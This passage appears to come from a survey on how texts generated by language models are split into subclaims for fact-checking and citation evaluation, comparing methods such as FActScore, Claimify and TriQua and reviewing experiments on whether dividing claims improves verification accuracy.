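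On this approach, the Hitchcock sentence has three clauses, about his death, his legacy and the effect of his films. The clause about his death stays whole because "he died on April 29, 1980" and "he died in Bel-Air" both report the death and so overlap. It is less clear whether the clause about the films should stay whole, because the claims that they captivate audiences and that they inspire filmmakers seem about as separate as the claims about Obama's office and his children. A strict reader could therefore count more than three statements.

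FActScore, a metric that Min and colleagues published in 2023, usually divides more finely. It splits a text into sentences and prompts a language model to break each sentence into "independent facts". The prompt includes eight worked examples, one of them chosen for its similarity to the sentence at hand. Wanner and colleagues ran this prompt on the Hitchcock sentence and got six subclaims:

- He died on April 29, 1980.
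- He died in Bel-Air, California.
- He left behind a legacy of films.
- His films were suspenseful and thrilling.
- His films continue to captivate audiences.
- His films continue to inspire filmmakers.

Once the sentence is split into subclaims, an error in the date no longer affects the claim about the place. But the subclaims omit that the legacy is rich and that the films inspire audiences and captivate filmmakers.

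The finest division draws on philosophy. In Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, all facts are composed of atomic ones, each of which is a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. Neo-Davidsonian analysis, which builds on work by the philosopher Donald Davidson, treats events as individuals too. On this view, "Hitchcock died in Bel-Air in April 1980" has roughly this form:

∃*e* [ death(*e*) ∧ of(*e*, Hitchcock) ∧ in(*e*, Bel-Air) ∧ month(*e*, April) ∧ year(*e*, 1980) ]

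In words, there was an event *e* that was a death, it was Hitchcock's, it happened in Bel-Air, and so on. Each part describes one thing or relates two things, and each can become a separate sentence. When Wanner and colleagues divided the full Hitchcock sentence this way by hand, they got 15 subclaims. Six concern the death alone, including "Alfred Hitchcock's death occurred on the 29th day of a month" and "Bel-Air is in California."

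To automate the method, they divided 21 example sentences by hand and put some of them in the prompt in place of FActScore's divisions. The model then produced eight subclaims for the Hitchcock sentence. It separated "suspenseful" from "thrilling", which no other automatic method did, but it left the date in one piece and dropped "rich".

| Division | Statements | What happens to the death |
|---|---|---|
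| Whole sentence | 1 | It is part of the one statement |
| Clauses | 3 or more | One statement with date and place |
| FActScore | 6 | Date and place are separate |
| Russellian, by a model | 8 | Date and place are separate |
| Russellian, by hand | 15 | Death, month, day, year, Bel-Air and California |

The formula also shows how fine division can lose information. All of its parts describe the same event *e*, but once they become separate sentences, only their wording can indicate that they share an event. "Hitchcock's death" identifies the event because he died only once. But suppose a runner won a European medal in 1982 and a national medal in 1986. "She won a European medal" and "she won a medal in 1986" are both true, but "she won a European medal in 1986" is false. In general, ∃*e* [A(*e*) ∧ B(*e*)] entails both ∃*e* A(*e*) and ∃*e* B(*e*), but those two together don't entail ∃*e*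 [A(*e*) ∧ B(*e*)].

### Why there is no agreed smallest unit

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) conclude that the search for atomic claims has no clear endpoint. Their example is the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It obviously divides into one claim for each state, but one could also extract the claims that some state has banned plastic bags, that California has banned something, and even that "California exists". They leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good division.

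Wanner and colleagues avoid the subclaim "California exists" by choosing not to count existence as a property, which is sensible but not the only option. They also considered a similar theory by Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose elementary propositions had to be independent of one another. Wittgenstein later gave it up, partly because even two very simple propositions can conflict. If a spot is red all over, for example, it can't be blue all over. Wanner and colleagues require only that the original sentence make each subclaim.

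Dividing a text too finely can also remove a claim about how two parts are connected. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, call "atomic" a subjective term and give the example "Canada is a constitutional monarchy, and as such, it does not have a king." A checker can treat this as one claim or as two. While Elizabeth II was queen, both halves were true, so a checker that tested them separately would have missed the error in "as such", which wrongly implies that a constitutional monarchy can't have a king.

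These choices greatly affect how many statements a text is divided into. Wanner and colleagues applied several methods to the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models. Among the prompts from earlier work, Kamoi and colleagues' produced an average of 20.2 subclaims per biography, FActScore's 32.6, and Sihao Chen and colleagues' 32.9. The Russellian prompt produced 43.5, more than twice as many as Kamoi and colleagues' prompt. Any score that counts subclaims therefore depends partly on the prompt.

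The worked examples in a prompt seem to matter more than the instructions. The FActScore and Chen prompts have different instructions but the same examples, and they produced nearly the same number of statements. The Russellian prompt uses the same example sentences but divides them more finely, and it produced a third more statements.

Wanner and colleagues rank methods by how many subclaims the original sentence supports, which puts their own method first with 42.3 per biography. This measure also rewards repetition, so a higher count is not always better. For Hitchcock, their method produced both "Alfred Hitchcock had a legacy" and "Alfred Hitchcock left behind his legacy". FActScore's prompt produced more repetition on a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees, restating the same claim with one more detail each time. Five of its nine subclaims mention his master's degree,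 so if he had never earned one, that single mistake would count five times.

### Do people divide text the same way?

People also disagree about the right size for a statement. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) annotated 13 German administrative documents by hand, and two people independently annotated three of them. Seven language models, given the same guidelines, divided 800 documents. Agreement varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models, even after several revisions of the guidelines. They differed most on how finely to divide conjunctions and conditions, and on whether to repeat a condition in every subclaim that depends on it. For example, Schmidt and colleagues ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall." The human comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three documents and two people.

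*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) defines an atomic claim as one that is indivisible, complete in meaning, verifiable and independent of its context. Annotators divided 500 long Chinese answers into 4,956 claims, about ten per answer, and the researchers compared these with the claims that several models produced. With three examples in the prompt, the best model had an F1 score of only 21% for exact matches and 44% for close ones. After fine-tuning on 350 of the annotated answers, the same model reached 41% and 66%. The models were small by current standards, which partly explains the low scores. But such a large gain from 350 examples suggests that much of the model's earlier difficulty came from not knowing the annotators' conventions.

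The results from Factcheck-Bench are more encouraging. Both ChatGPT and human annotators divided 277 sentences from ChatGPT's answers into factual claims. The number of claims differed for 66 sentences (24%), with ChatGPT producing more than the annotators for 48 and fewer for 18. The other 211 sentences gave 521 claims, and the human and ChatGPT versions had almost the same wording, with a word overlap of 0.88.

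However, the annotators' software showed them the automatic division, which they could then edit, and people tend to leave a reasonable suggestion alone. Pairs of annotators also discussed their differences until they agreed. The result shows that people find ChatGPT's divisions acceptable, but not that they would have divided the text the same way, which may be why the agreement is so much higher than in the Chinese study.

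### Giving a subclaim its context back

A subclaim often depends on words elsewhere in the original text. Decontextualization means rewriting the subclaim so that a reader can understand it without that text. In principle this is the same as writing out its explicature, but small units need it far more often than large ones.

Replacing pronouns isn't always enough to make a claim clear outside its original text. In Factcheck-Bench, one claim taken from a ChatGPT sentence about Elizabeth II's role as queen of Canada is that she is also queen of "15 other Commonwealth realms". A reader who sees only the claim can't tell which realm "other" excludes. Wang and colleagues suggest either changing the number, so that she is queen of 16 realms including Canada, or saying that she is queen of 15 realms other than Canada.

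Names can also be ambiguous. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which states that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the subclaim reads "Ann Jansson was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", a checker can wrongly accept it based on a page about another athlete with the same name. Writing "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" in the subclaim avoids this.

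Identifying her as the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF would be even clearer. But a source would then have to confirm her birthday and club as well as the medal, and many pages about the right Ann Jansson don't give her birthday. The extra details also make the subclaim large again, and they could be wrong.

Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose "molecular facts", which are larger than atomic facts but no larger than necessary. They set two criteria:

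1. **Decontextuality.** On its own, the rewritten claim *m* must be true under the same conditions as the original claim *c* is in its context.
2. **Minimality.** Among the set *M* of rewrites that meet the first criterion, choose the one that the most documents fully support.

If *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support *m*, the second criterion selects

*m*\* = argmax over *m* in *M* of |*E*(*m*)|

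The details used to identify the subject of a statement should be ones that sources commonly mention. For a man called Jason Martin, "rugby player" is better than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", provided it is enough to single him out.

No system can count every supporting document, so the method approximates the criterion with two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo. The first checks for several people or things with the same name and, if there are any, identifies what kind of detail would distinguish them, such as profession or birth year. The second adds that detail to the claim, using the original text. The method assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous, and it will miss a namesake outside the model's knowledge.

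Gunjal and Durrett also measured how often added context creates a problem. They decontextualized 812 claims from Factcheck-Bench with two existing kinds of prompt, then had a model write articles that supported everything in the original answer except one detail. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. An article that gives the album's name and release date without mentioning that it is a compilation supports the original claim but not the rewritten one.

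With a simple prompt, 13.4% of all claims went from supported to unsupported in this way, compared with 3.9% for a more careful prompt from a fact-checking system called SAFE. The researchers judged that 72.5% and 43.8% of these cases, respectively, did contain too much added information, or about 10% and 2% of all claims. They wrote the articles to expose the problem, so these figures show how often it could arise, not how often it does with real sources.

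Metropolitansky and Larson argue instead that people can't reliably judge how much context is "enough", and that missing context matters in fact-checking only if it would change the verdict. In a claim about the Florida recount and George W. Bush's presidency, "the court" needs no further detail because only one court fits. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if he was talking about electric vehicles on a podcast, a checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI and wrongly reject the claim.

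To test a claim *C*, they write a version *C*max with as much context as possible and search for evidence for each. Then they check whether the two verdicts match, and whether the evidence for *C* also supports *C*max. Another of their examples shows why matching verdicts are not enough for attribution. A text describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the subclaim is "Miller has been described as an architect." A search for the subclaim might return a page about John Miller, who designs buildings. Both versions would be judged supported, but the subclaim's citation would lead to a page about the wrong man.

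They adapted this example from the Russellian divisions that Wanner and colleagues had written by hand, which include the same subclaim about Miller. Dividing the text very finely here changes the meaning of "architect" and leaves it unclear who Miller is.

### Newer ways to choose the unit

Three recent methods deal with this tension differently. Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson introduced in the same paper, addresses ambiguity before dividing the text. It removes unverifiable material, then uses a language model to check whether the remaining sentence has more than one reading. The ambiguity may come from reference, as with "they" or "next year", or from grammar. For example, the statement that AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each.

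The model then judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the question and the surrounding text. They would agree if the text explains that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, but not if it only calls both companies "environmental pioneers". When readers wouldn't agree, Claimify discards the sentence, much as AIS assigns NULL to a reply with no explicature. Claimify is stricter because it discards the whole sentence even if other parts are clear.

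When Claimify does extract a claim, it usually puts information inferred from the context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Readers can then see which words weren't in the original sentence and are therefore most likely to be wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot and found that it outperformed earlier methods on their own criteria.

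*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the context but stores it separately from the main claim. Its example is the claim that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker, an earlier system that writes every fact as a subject, a relation and an object, splits this claim into three facts. The first, that France has a population of 64.5 million, is misleading without the other two. VeriScore, another earlier system, keeps everything in one sentence, so a wrong year makes the whole claim fail.

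TriQua uses a base triple with qualifiers attached:

(France, has population of, 64.5 million), with the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments as qualifiers

The checker receives all of this together, so it can look for the right population figure and still mark only the year as wrong. A base triple with *m* qualifiers counts as *m* + 1 units, so TriQua can count small units while keeping the context of a larger statement. From 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua extracted 3,565 facts containing 5,622 units, while VeriScore extracted 3,567 facts.

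Liu and colleagues had two language models judge the quality of the divisions. On the biographies, all three systems stayed faithful to the text at least 99% of the time. On 200 longer answers about more abstract subjects, one judge rated 98.5% of TriQua's facts as supported by the original text, compared with 97.0% of VeriScore's and 92.9% of RefChecker's. VeriScore's claims were more often understandable on their own (98.0%, against 95.4% for TriQua), but it sometimes made them so by adding context that wasn't in the text. The first judge was the same model that had made the divisions, but the second, from another developer, ranked the systems in the same order on these answers.

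In medicine, even a claim with all its names filled in can be too small. A doctor who calls a test result high is relying on both the measured value and the normal range. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) therefore group related clauses into "snippets" in *MedSNIP*. They started from 276 answers that earlier researchers had divided into 5,755 claims, which physicians had marked true or false. Six annotators regrouped these claims into 2,524 snippets using six patterns. The answers were replies to health questions from the public and to exam-style questions that describe a patient.

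| Pattern | What annotators do | Share of snippets, public questions | Share of snippets, patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of features, causes or factors | Merge | 58% | 26% |
| Chain of causes or conditions | Merge | 9% | 9% |
| Conclusion with its premises | Merge | 7% | 17% |
| Self-contained fact | Keep separate | 18% | 30% |
| Change of topic | Keep separate | 1% | 2% |
| Distinct facts about one subject | Keep separate | 7% | 17% |

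The same patterns occur in both types of answer, but at very different rates. Answers to the public mostly contain lists, such as lists of side effects, whereas answers about patients more often contain arguments for a diagnosis. Each snippet also has two labels, one for whether it is true in general and one for whether it is right for the patient in question. The labels differed for 124 snippets (4.9%), mostly in the patient cases. A subclaim that leaves out the patient can't capture that a recommendation is medically sound in general but wrong for that patient.

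The annotators agreed fairly well on where snippets begin and end, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they could see which claims the physicians had marked false, and one of their rules was to keep an isolated false claim apart from the true ones around it, so that the error wouldn't be missed in a large snippet. A system dividing new text can't follow that rule, because the errors haven't been marked yet. Models also differ in how many claims they group together. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.4 put an average of 3.4 claims in each snippet and Llama-3.1-8B put 1.4, compared with 2.3 for the human annotators.

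### What a good division needs

The subclaims should cover everything in the text that someone could check. If the division leaves out a false detail, no later step can catch it. Wanner and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A division that contains only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" would make the text look entirely correct, although Babbage was English.

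A division should also add no claims that are missing from the original text. An added statement such as "Charles Babbage was a dancer" would count against a text that never called him one. Language models make this mistake fairly rarely. With the Russellian and earlier prompts, the original sentence supported 96 to 98% of the subclaims on average. For a method that relied on a grammatical parser, the figure was 86%, and that method once produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a description of Nash's degrees. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any subclaim that the original sentence doesn't support.

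That filter needs a reliable judge. When Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 extracted claims by hand, a standard entailment model's labels differed from theirs on 32 or 12 claims, depending on how they set it up. Labels from a prompted GPT-4o differed on only 5.

Each subclaim must also make sense without the original text. For attribution, it should include enough context to lead to a page about the right person and event, even if a vaguer claim would get the same verdict.

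None of this requires dividing a text finely, or at all. An undivided sentence covers everything it states and adds nothing, and a careful rewrite can make it independent of its context. The right size for a statement depends on what the division is for. Worledge and colleagues favour clauses partly because different sources can then support different parts of a sentence. An editor correcting the Hitchcock sentence might want the day and the month in separate statements, to see which one is wrong. A reader who wants to know when and where Hitchcock died needs only one statement and a link to an obituary.

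## Does dividing a text make checking it more accurate?

A source supports the sentence "Hitchcock died in 1980 and left behind a legacy of films" exactly when it supports both halves. The same is true of any sentence that only joins claims with "and":

*P* supports (*A* ∧ *B*) if and only if *P* supports *A* and *P* supports *B*

The main argument for dividing a text before checking it is that each subclaim should be easier to judge than the whole sentence. If a sentence is a conjunction of subclaims, a checker can judge them one at a time and accept the sentence when it has accepted all of them. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) bases a checking method on this idea.

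The rule holds exactly for logical entailment, but AIS requires only a chosen level of confidence, and a hearer can be less confident in a conjunction than in any of its parts. Someone who is 95% sure that a source supports each of five unrelated claims should be only about 77% sure that it supports all five.

Dividing a text also shows where a mistake is. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) discusses an AI-written summary of an interview. According to the summary, some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the interview, the guest accepts the excuse about weather and rejects the one about labour. Only one of the summary's four subclaims is therefore unsupported, the claim that experts disagree about the weather.

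Some applications need a text divided into separate claims. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) checks answers to veterinary questions and rates how much harm each subclaim could do if it were wrong. An unsupported drug dose matters more than an unsupported publication year, and a checker can treat them differently only if they are separate claims.

### Sentences that mean more than their parts

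Many sentences claim a connection between their parts, and dividing them can drop that claim. For example, a trial report might not support the sentence "Because the drug lowered blood pressure, deaths fell" even if it supports both parts. It might confirm that the drug lowered blood pressure and that deaths fell, but attribute the fall in deaths to better nursing. Some prompts can lead to this error, such as the division prompt in *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), which instructs the model to split "A because B" into A and B.

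Splitting a conditional causes the opposite error. Dividing "If the patient has kidney disease, the dose should be halved" into "the patient has kidney disease" and "the dose should be halved" produces two claims that aren't in the original. A guideline containing the original sentence supports neither claim, so a checker that splits it this way will reject a supported statement.

Dividing a text can separate a reported statement from its source. One of Tran and colleagues' examples is the claim that a Facebook post says 11 photos are from the 1918 flu pandemic. FActScore's prompt turned this into two subclaims that weakened the reference to the post. If a subclaim becomes "the photos are from the 1918 flu pandemic", an article debunking the post will contradict it, even though the article supports the original claim about what the post says.

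Dividing a sentence can also lose the order of events. Most readers take "the engineer reported the fault and was fired" to mean that the report came first, so the explicature should include that order. Suppose that, according to a source, the company fired her in March and she reported the fault in May. The source supports each part separately, but not the suggestion that she was fired for reporting the fault.

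A careful division can keep these links. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) have their model list the causal, temporal and other relations in a sentence before dividing it, and then preserve them in the subclaims. But a subclaim that preserves "because" has to include both the cause and the effect, so it is about as long as the original sentence, and the checker still has to make the hardest judgment. The experiments below average over all kinds of sentences, so they don't show how often a lost link leads to a wrong verdict.

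### How errors add up

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported subclaims, and a sentence passes only if all of its subclaims pass. If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting a supported sentence with *n* subclaims is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of valid subclaims, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly rejects at least one is about 23% for a sentence with five subclaims and 40% for a sentence with ten. If the same checker wrongly rejected 10% of five-part sentences when it read them whole, its error rate on subclaims would have to fall to about 2% for checking them separately to be as accurate.

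Errors on subclaims from the same sentence are rarely independent, though, because the subclaims share names and often a source. A checker that doesn't recognise "veneman" in a document as Ann Veneman may reject every subclaim about her. The checker would wrongly reject 5% of five-part sentences if the errors always coincided and 25% if they never did. The 23% calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case, and the true figure is probably well below it.

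The same strictness helps to catch unsupported sentences. If one of the five subclaims is unsupported, and the checker wrongly accepts 20% of unsupported subclaims, it accepts the sentence only when it accepts that subclaim and the other four. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.95⁴, or about 16%. With two unsupported subclaims, it is about 3%. Correlated errors make the checker less accurate here, because a checker that misses one of the two is then more likely to miss the other.

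Strict division tends to produce more false rejections and fewer false acceptances. Whether this raises accuracy depends partly on how many of the sentences were supported, which affects how to interpret several of the experiments.

### Checking the same claims whole and divided

Tang and colleagues made the comparison in 2024 on a collection of datasets in which people had judged whether documents supported claims, most of which language models had written. They divided each claim into two to four subclaims and counted it as supported only if the checker accepted every subclaim. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones.

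Dividing the text raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6%. Seven smaller, specialised checkers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points, with no clear pattern. Since division multiplied the cost by two to four, Tang and colleagues advised against it until someone could show a clear benefit. Their own best model lost 1.4 points. They had trained it on examples that required checking several facts at once, so it had presumably learned to do this without the text being divided first.

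In that experiment, the checker was given the same document for every subclaim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether the evidence was the problem. They divided 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators judged each subclaim against news articles from the time and marked the sentences that justified their verdict. The researchers then excluded the unverified rumours and had Qwen3-14B classify each remaining rumour, as a whole, as true or false. They varied the input the model received. The table reports macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each verdict and averages the results.

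| What the model received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim with all evidence | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Subclaims, all evidence repeated for each | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Subclaims, each with its own evidence | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Subclaims with human verdicts, all evidence repeated | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Subclaims with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 | 0.656 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that dividing a claim helps only when each subclaim has its own matched evidence and a reliable verdict. Only the last row shows a clear gain, but there the model also received the human verdict on every subclaim. A system that produced those verdicts itself would already have done most of the checking. With matched evidence alone, macro-F1 was slightly lower than for the undivided claim and balanced accuracy was slightly higher, so the experiment doesn't show that matched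 evidence is enough to improve accuracy.

Matching evidence to subclaims did protect against mistakes. When the model received Qwen's own verdicts on the subclaims, macro-F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence, on a smaller test set. A second, weaker model judged the subclaims much less accurately than Qwen, but its verdicts led to nearly the same final scores. Akhter and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model abstaining more often, since an abstention does less damage than a wrong verdict. It answered "unverified" for 35% of subclaims, compared with 16% for Qwen. This explanation is tentative because the final scores from its verdicts with matched evidence varied a lot between runs.

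Dividing the claims didn't help on two other datasets, where only repeated evidence was available and the model had no verdicts. Macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on claims from many fields. It fell from 0.737 to 0.725 on claims about COVID-19, which is too small a change to mean much.

### Finding evidence for each subclaim

CLATTER prompts a model to look for evidence as part of its reasoning. The model is asked to divide the claim into subclaims, search the source for a passage that supports or contradicts each one, label each as supported, contradicted or neither, and then combine the labels. Eliav and colleagues compared this with asking directly for a verdict, using four reasoning models and four standard ones on three datasets. The reasoning models gained 3.8 points of accuracy on average, about twice as much as the standard models. All four standard models became less accurate on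 summaries of dialogue.

To find out which step mattered, they added the steps one at a time on 100 examples from each dataset. These are the average accuracies across the eight models:

| Instructions | Cited search answers | Long answers | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 71.0% | 82.6% | 68.8% |
| + division | 71.1% | 80.5% | 68.3% |
| + three labels instead of two | 73.1% | 79.5% | 72.3% |
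| + evidence for each subclaim | 74.5% | 83.1% | 71.6% |

Division alone lowered the average slightly. Only the full procedure beat the plain verdict on all three datasets, by 2.3 points on average. No test required the model to quote evidence without dividing the claim. Having to quote evidence may make the model read the source more carefully, and division may contribute little to the gain.

### The largest reported gains

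Tran and colleagues report much bigger improvements. Their checker was a version of Qwen3-8B trained to judge entailment, and they tested it on whole claims, claims divided with CREDENCE, and claims divided with FActScore's prompt.

| Benchmark | Whole claim | CREDENCE division | FActScore division |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth (health news) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
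| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

They explain the SciFact result with a pair of claims about a gene variant in nerve cells. In both, the variant increases two substances linked to Alzheimer's disease, but in the first it also delays the degeneration of certain cells, while in the second it causes that degeneration. The checker accepted both claims when it read them whole, presumably because the parts they share were well supported. When the claims were divided, it checked the last part of each separately and correctly rejected the second claim.

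Division should work this way, but it probably doesn't account for a gain of 26 points. SciFact contains 64 supported claims and 124 refuted ones, so a checker that always answered "refuted" would score 66%, compared with 54% for checking whole claims. The baseline was so weak that almost any change that produced more rejections would have raised the score. Also, only 12% of the claims join distinct assertions with a conjunction, although others may be complex in other ways.

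Tran and colleagues also don't make clear how they combined the verdicts. They say in one place that they took the majority verdict, and in another that they rejected the claim if any subclaim was refuted. The second rule would make the checker more likely to give the more common answer on SciFact.

The FActScore column is more informative than the size of the gains because it shows how much the result depends on the way the text is divided. With the same checker and claims, one way of dividing raised accuracy on CovidFact by 2 points and another lowered it by 20. A finding that division helps or hurts may therefore apply only to the prompt used to divide the text.

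### Numerical claims

Chungkham and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, found that breaking claims into yes/no questions hurt a system that was already working well. The system judged whether claims involving numbers and dates, such as the amount that Kenyans abroad sent home in 2021, were true, false or conflicting. Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten separate lines of reasoning for each claim, and a second model, trained for the purpose, picked the best one.

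With division, macro-F1 fell from 53.2 to 51.8. Most of the loss came from conflicting claims, where the score dropped from 40.3 to 35.2. The score on false claims rose by a point. When the system took a majority vote over the ten lines instead of picking the best one, division made almost no difference overall.

Chungkham and colleagues found that some of the questions concerned side issues and misdirected the model's reasoning. They also argue that ten attempts at the whole claim already cover its various aspects, so dividing it adds little. Another plausible reason for the drop on conflicting claims is that whether the evidence conflicts often depends on how the parts of a claim fit together.

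### Comparing one division with another

Two further studies train a system to divide claims in a way that suits the checker. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure the size of a claim as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, and a claim with four has an atomicity of 2. With retrieved evidence, confidence peaked at one fact per claim for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and at four for a T5 model trained for fact-checking. Dividing text as finely as possible therefore doesn't suit every checker.

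Lu and colleagues trained a small network to decide, step by step, whether to split a claim in two. They rewarded it for raising the checker's confidence, because the new subclaims had no true-or-false labels. On claims from Perplexity's AI search with two or four facts, accuracy was on average 12 points higher than with fixed methods of dividing. On claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose but accuracy didn't. For four-fact ChatGPT claims checked with retrieved evidence, accuracy was 65%, against 81 to 89% for the fixed methods.

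They blame a checker too weak for ChatGPT's more complex claims, but the checker may instead have given every claim the same answer, most likely "false". That would explain why, on four-fact claims, several fixed methods scored exactly 83.5% on the ChatGPT data and exactly 39.2% on the Perplexity data under two different checking prompts. Small errors may have added up under the strict rule until almost no claim passed. A method that rejects fewer claims would then score higher on the Perplexity data, where most claims seem to be true, and lower on the ChatGPT data.

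The test claims were also unusually well suited to division. Lu and colleagues built them by merging pairs of single facts, so they mostly lacked the causal and other links that division can destroy.

Magomere and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to divide texts into subclaims. They first trained it on examples from a much larger model, then rewarded it when its subclaims led the checker to the right verdict and when another model rated them well formed. Across six test settings, it averaged a macro-F1 of 71.8 with about 8 subclaims per text. FActScore's prompt averaged 65.5 with 23 subclaims, and Lu and colleagues' method averaged 65.9 with fewer than 2.

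Dividing too little also caused errors. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, Lu and colleagues' method recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. The new method recognised 61% and 50% respectively, which is more even but still not far above chance. The two methods also used different checkers, so the difference isn't due only to division.

The two studies are good evidence that how a text is divided matters and that both extremes are risky. They can't show that dividing is better than not dividing, because neither tested undivided text.

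### Is bad division to blame?

If dividing a text often fails because models do it badly, better models would solve the problem. Magomere and colleagues cite works including *Decomposition Dilemmas*, by Hu, Long and Wang, on the usual faults: splitting too finely, losing context and leaving references unresolved.

But these faults don't seem common enough to explain the results. Eliav and colleagues checked by hand how two models reasoned about 40 claims. When the models followed the CLATTER instructions, the original claim supported 96 to 98% of the subclaims, and the subclaims together covered the whole claim in 92 to 95% of cases. Finding evidence improved the most. The models did it correctly for about 70% of subclaims without the instructions and 97 to 98% with them.

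Akhter and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion. They reviewed the subclaims by hand to make sure each was worth checking and understandable without the original claim. Dividing claims still did not clearly improve accuracy until the model also received the human verdicts.

Repeating subclaims may reduce accuracy more than outright mistakes do. In Magomere and colleagues' human evaluation, FActScore's divisions covered the original text well but almost always contained overlapping subclaims. Each extra subclaim gives the checker another chance to reject a supported sentence. This fits the poor results for FActScore's prompt on FEVER and CovidFact.

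### When division helps

Whether division helps depends partly on how strong the checker is. Hu, Long and Wang found that it helps weaker checkers more than stronger ones, according to Lu and colleagues. The CLATTER results partly support this. Of the four reasoning models, the two with the lower starting scores gained more than 5 points each, while o4-mini gained 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.0. But among Tang and colleagues' specialised checkers, the weakest lost the most. Division probably helps a checker that can judge a simple claim but overlooks parts of a long one. If the checker often misjudges simple claims too, division only gives it more chances to be wrong. Today's best models are much stronger than any checker in these comparisons, so division probably helps them less on ordinary sentences.

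Dividing a text also helps little if the text is already simple. CREDENCE added only 0.2 points on FEVER, whose claims are mostly simple. Division works best on a long passage of separate facts, where a checker can miss one error among many supported details. Even a long argument is poorly suited to division if its parts depend on each other.

The third condition is how the evidence is obtained. When different pages support different parts of a sentence, a search for the whole sentence may find none of them, while a search for each part finds them all. Tang and colleagues therefore limit their advice to the checking step, since division may still be necessary for retrieval. Better retrieval is arguably the best reason to divide a text, but the experiments in Tang and colleagues, Akhter and colleagues, and CLATTER all used evidence supplied in advance, so they could not measure this benefit.

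A sensible system could therefore divide a sentence to search for evidence, then check the whole sentence against all the evidence it found. It would need to check the subclaims separately only if the sentence failed, to show the reader which part to doubt. This avoids most of the extra computation and keeps every "because", "if" and "according to" in context during the main check.

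## How do verdicts on single statements add up to a verdict on the whole text?

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two scores that combine the verdicts on single statements into a score for the whole text. Later studies often adapt these scores. The paper treats each sentence as one statement and applies the "according to" test to it.

**Citation recall** is the share of statements needing support that their citations, taken together, fully support. **Citation precision** is the share of citations that help to support their statement:

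citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

Here N is the number of citations in the text, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statement on their own. T_ps is the number of partly supporting citations that earn credit. A partly supporting citation earns credit only if the statement's citations fully support it together and none does so alone.

Liu and colleagues explain this rule with the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels," which has a citation after each benefit. Page A mentions only cardiovascular health and page B only cholesterol, so each supports half of the sentence. Both citations count, because a system shouldn't lose points for combining sources.

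Suppose the answer continues with two more sentences:

| Sentence | What the cited pages support | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels. | A: cardiovascular health; B: cholesterol | Yes | A and B |
| Cycling is gentle on the knees and suits older riders. | C: everything; D: older riders only | Yes | C |
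| It also improves sleep and memory. | E: sleep only | No | None |

Recall is 2/3, or about 0.67. Precision is (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6, since C gives full support and A and B earn credit for partial support. The two combine into citation F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.63

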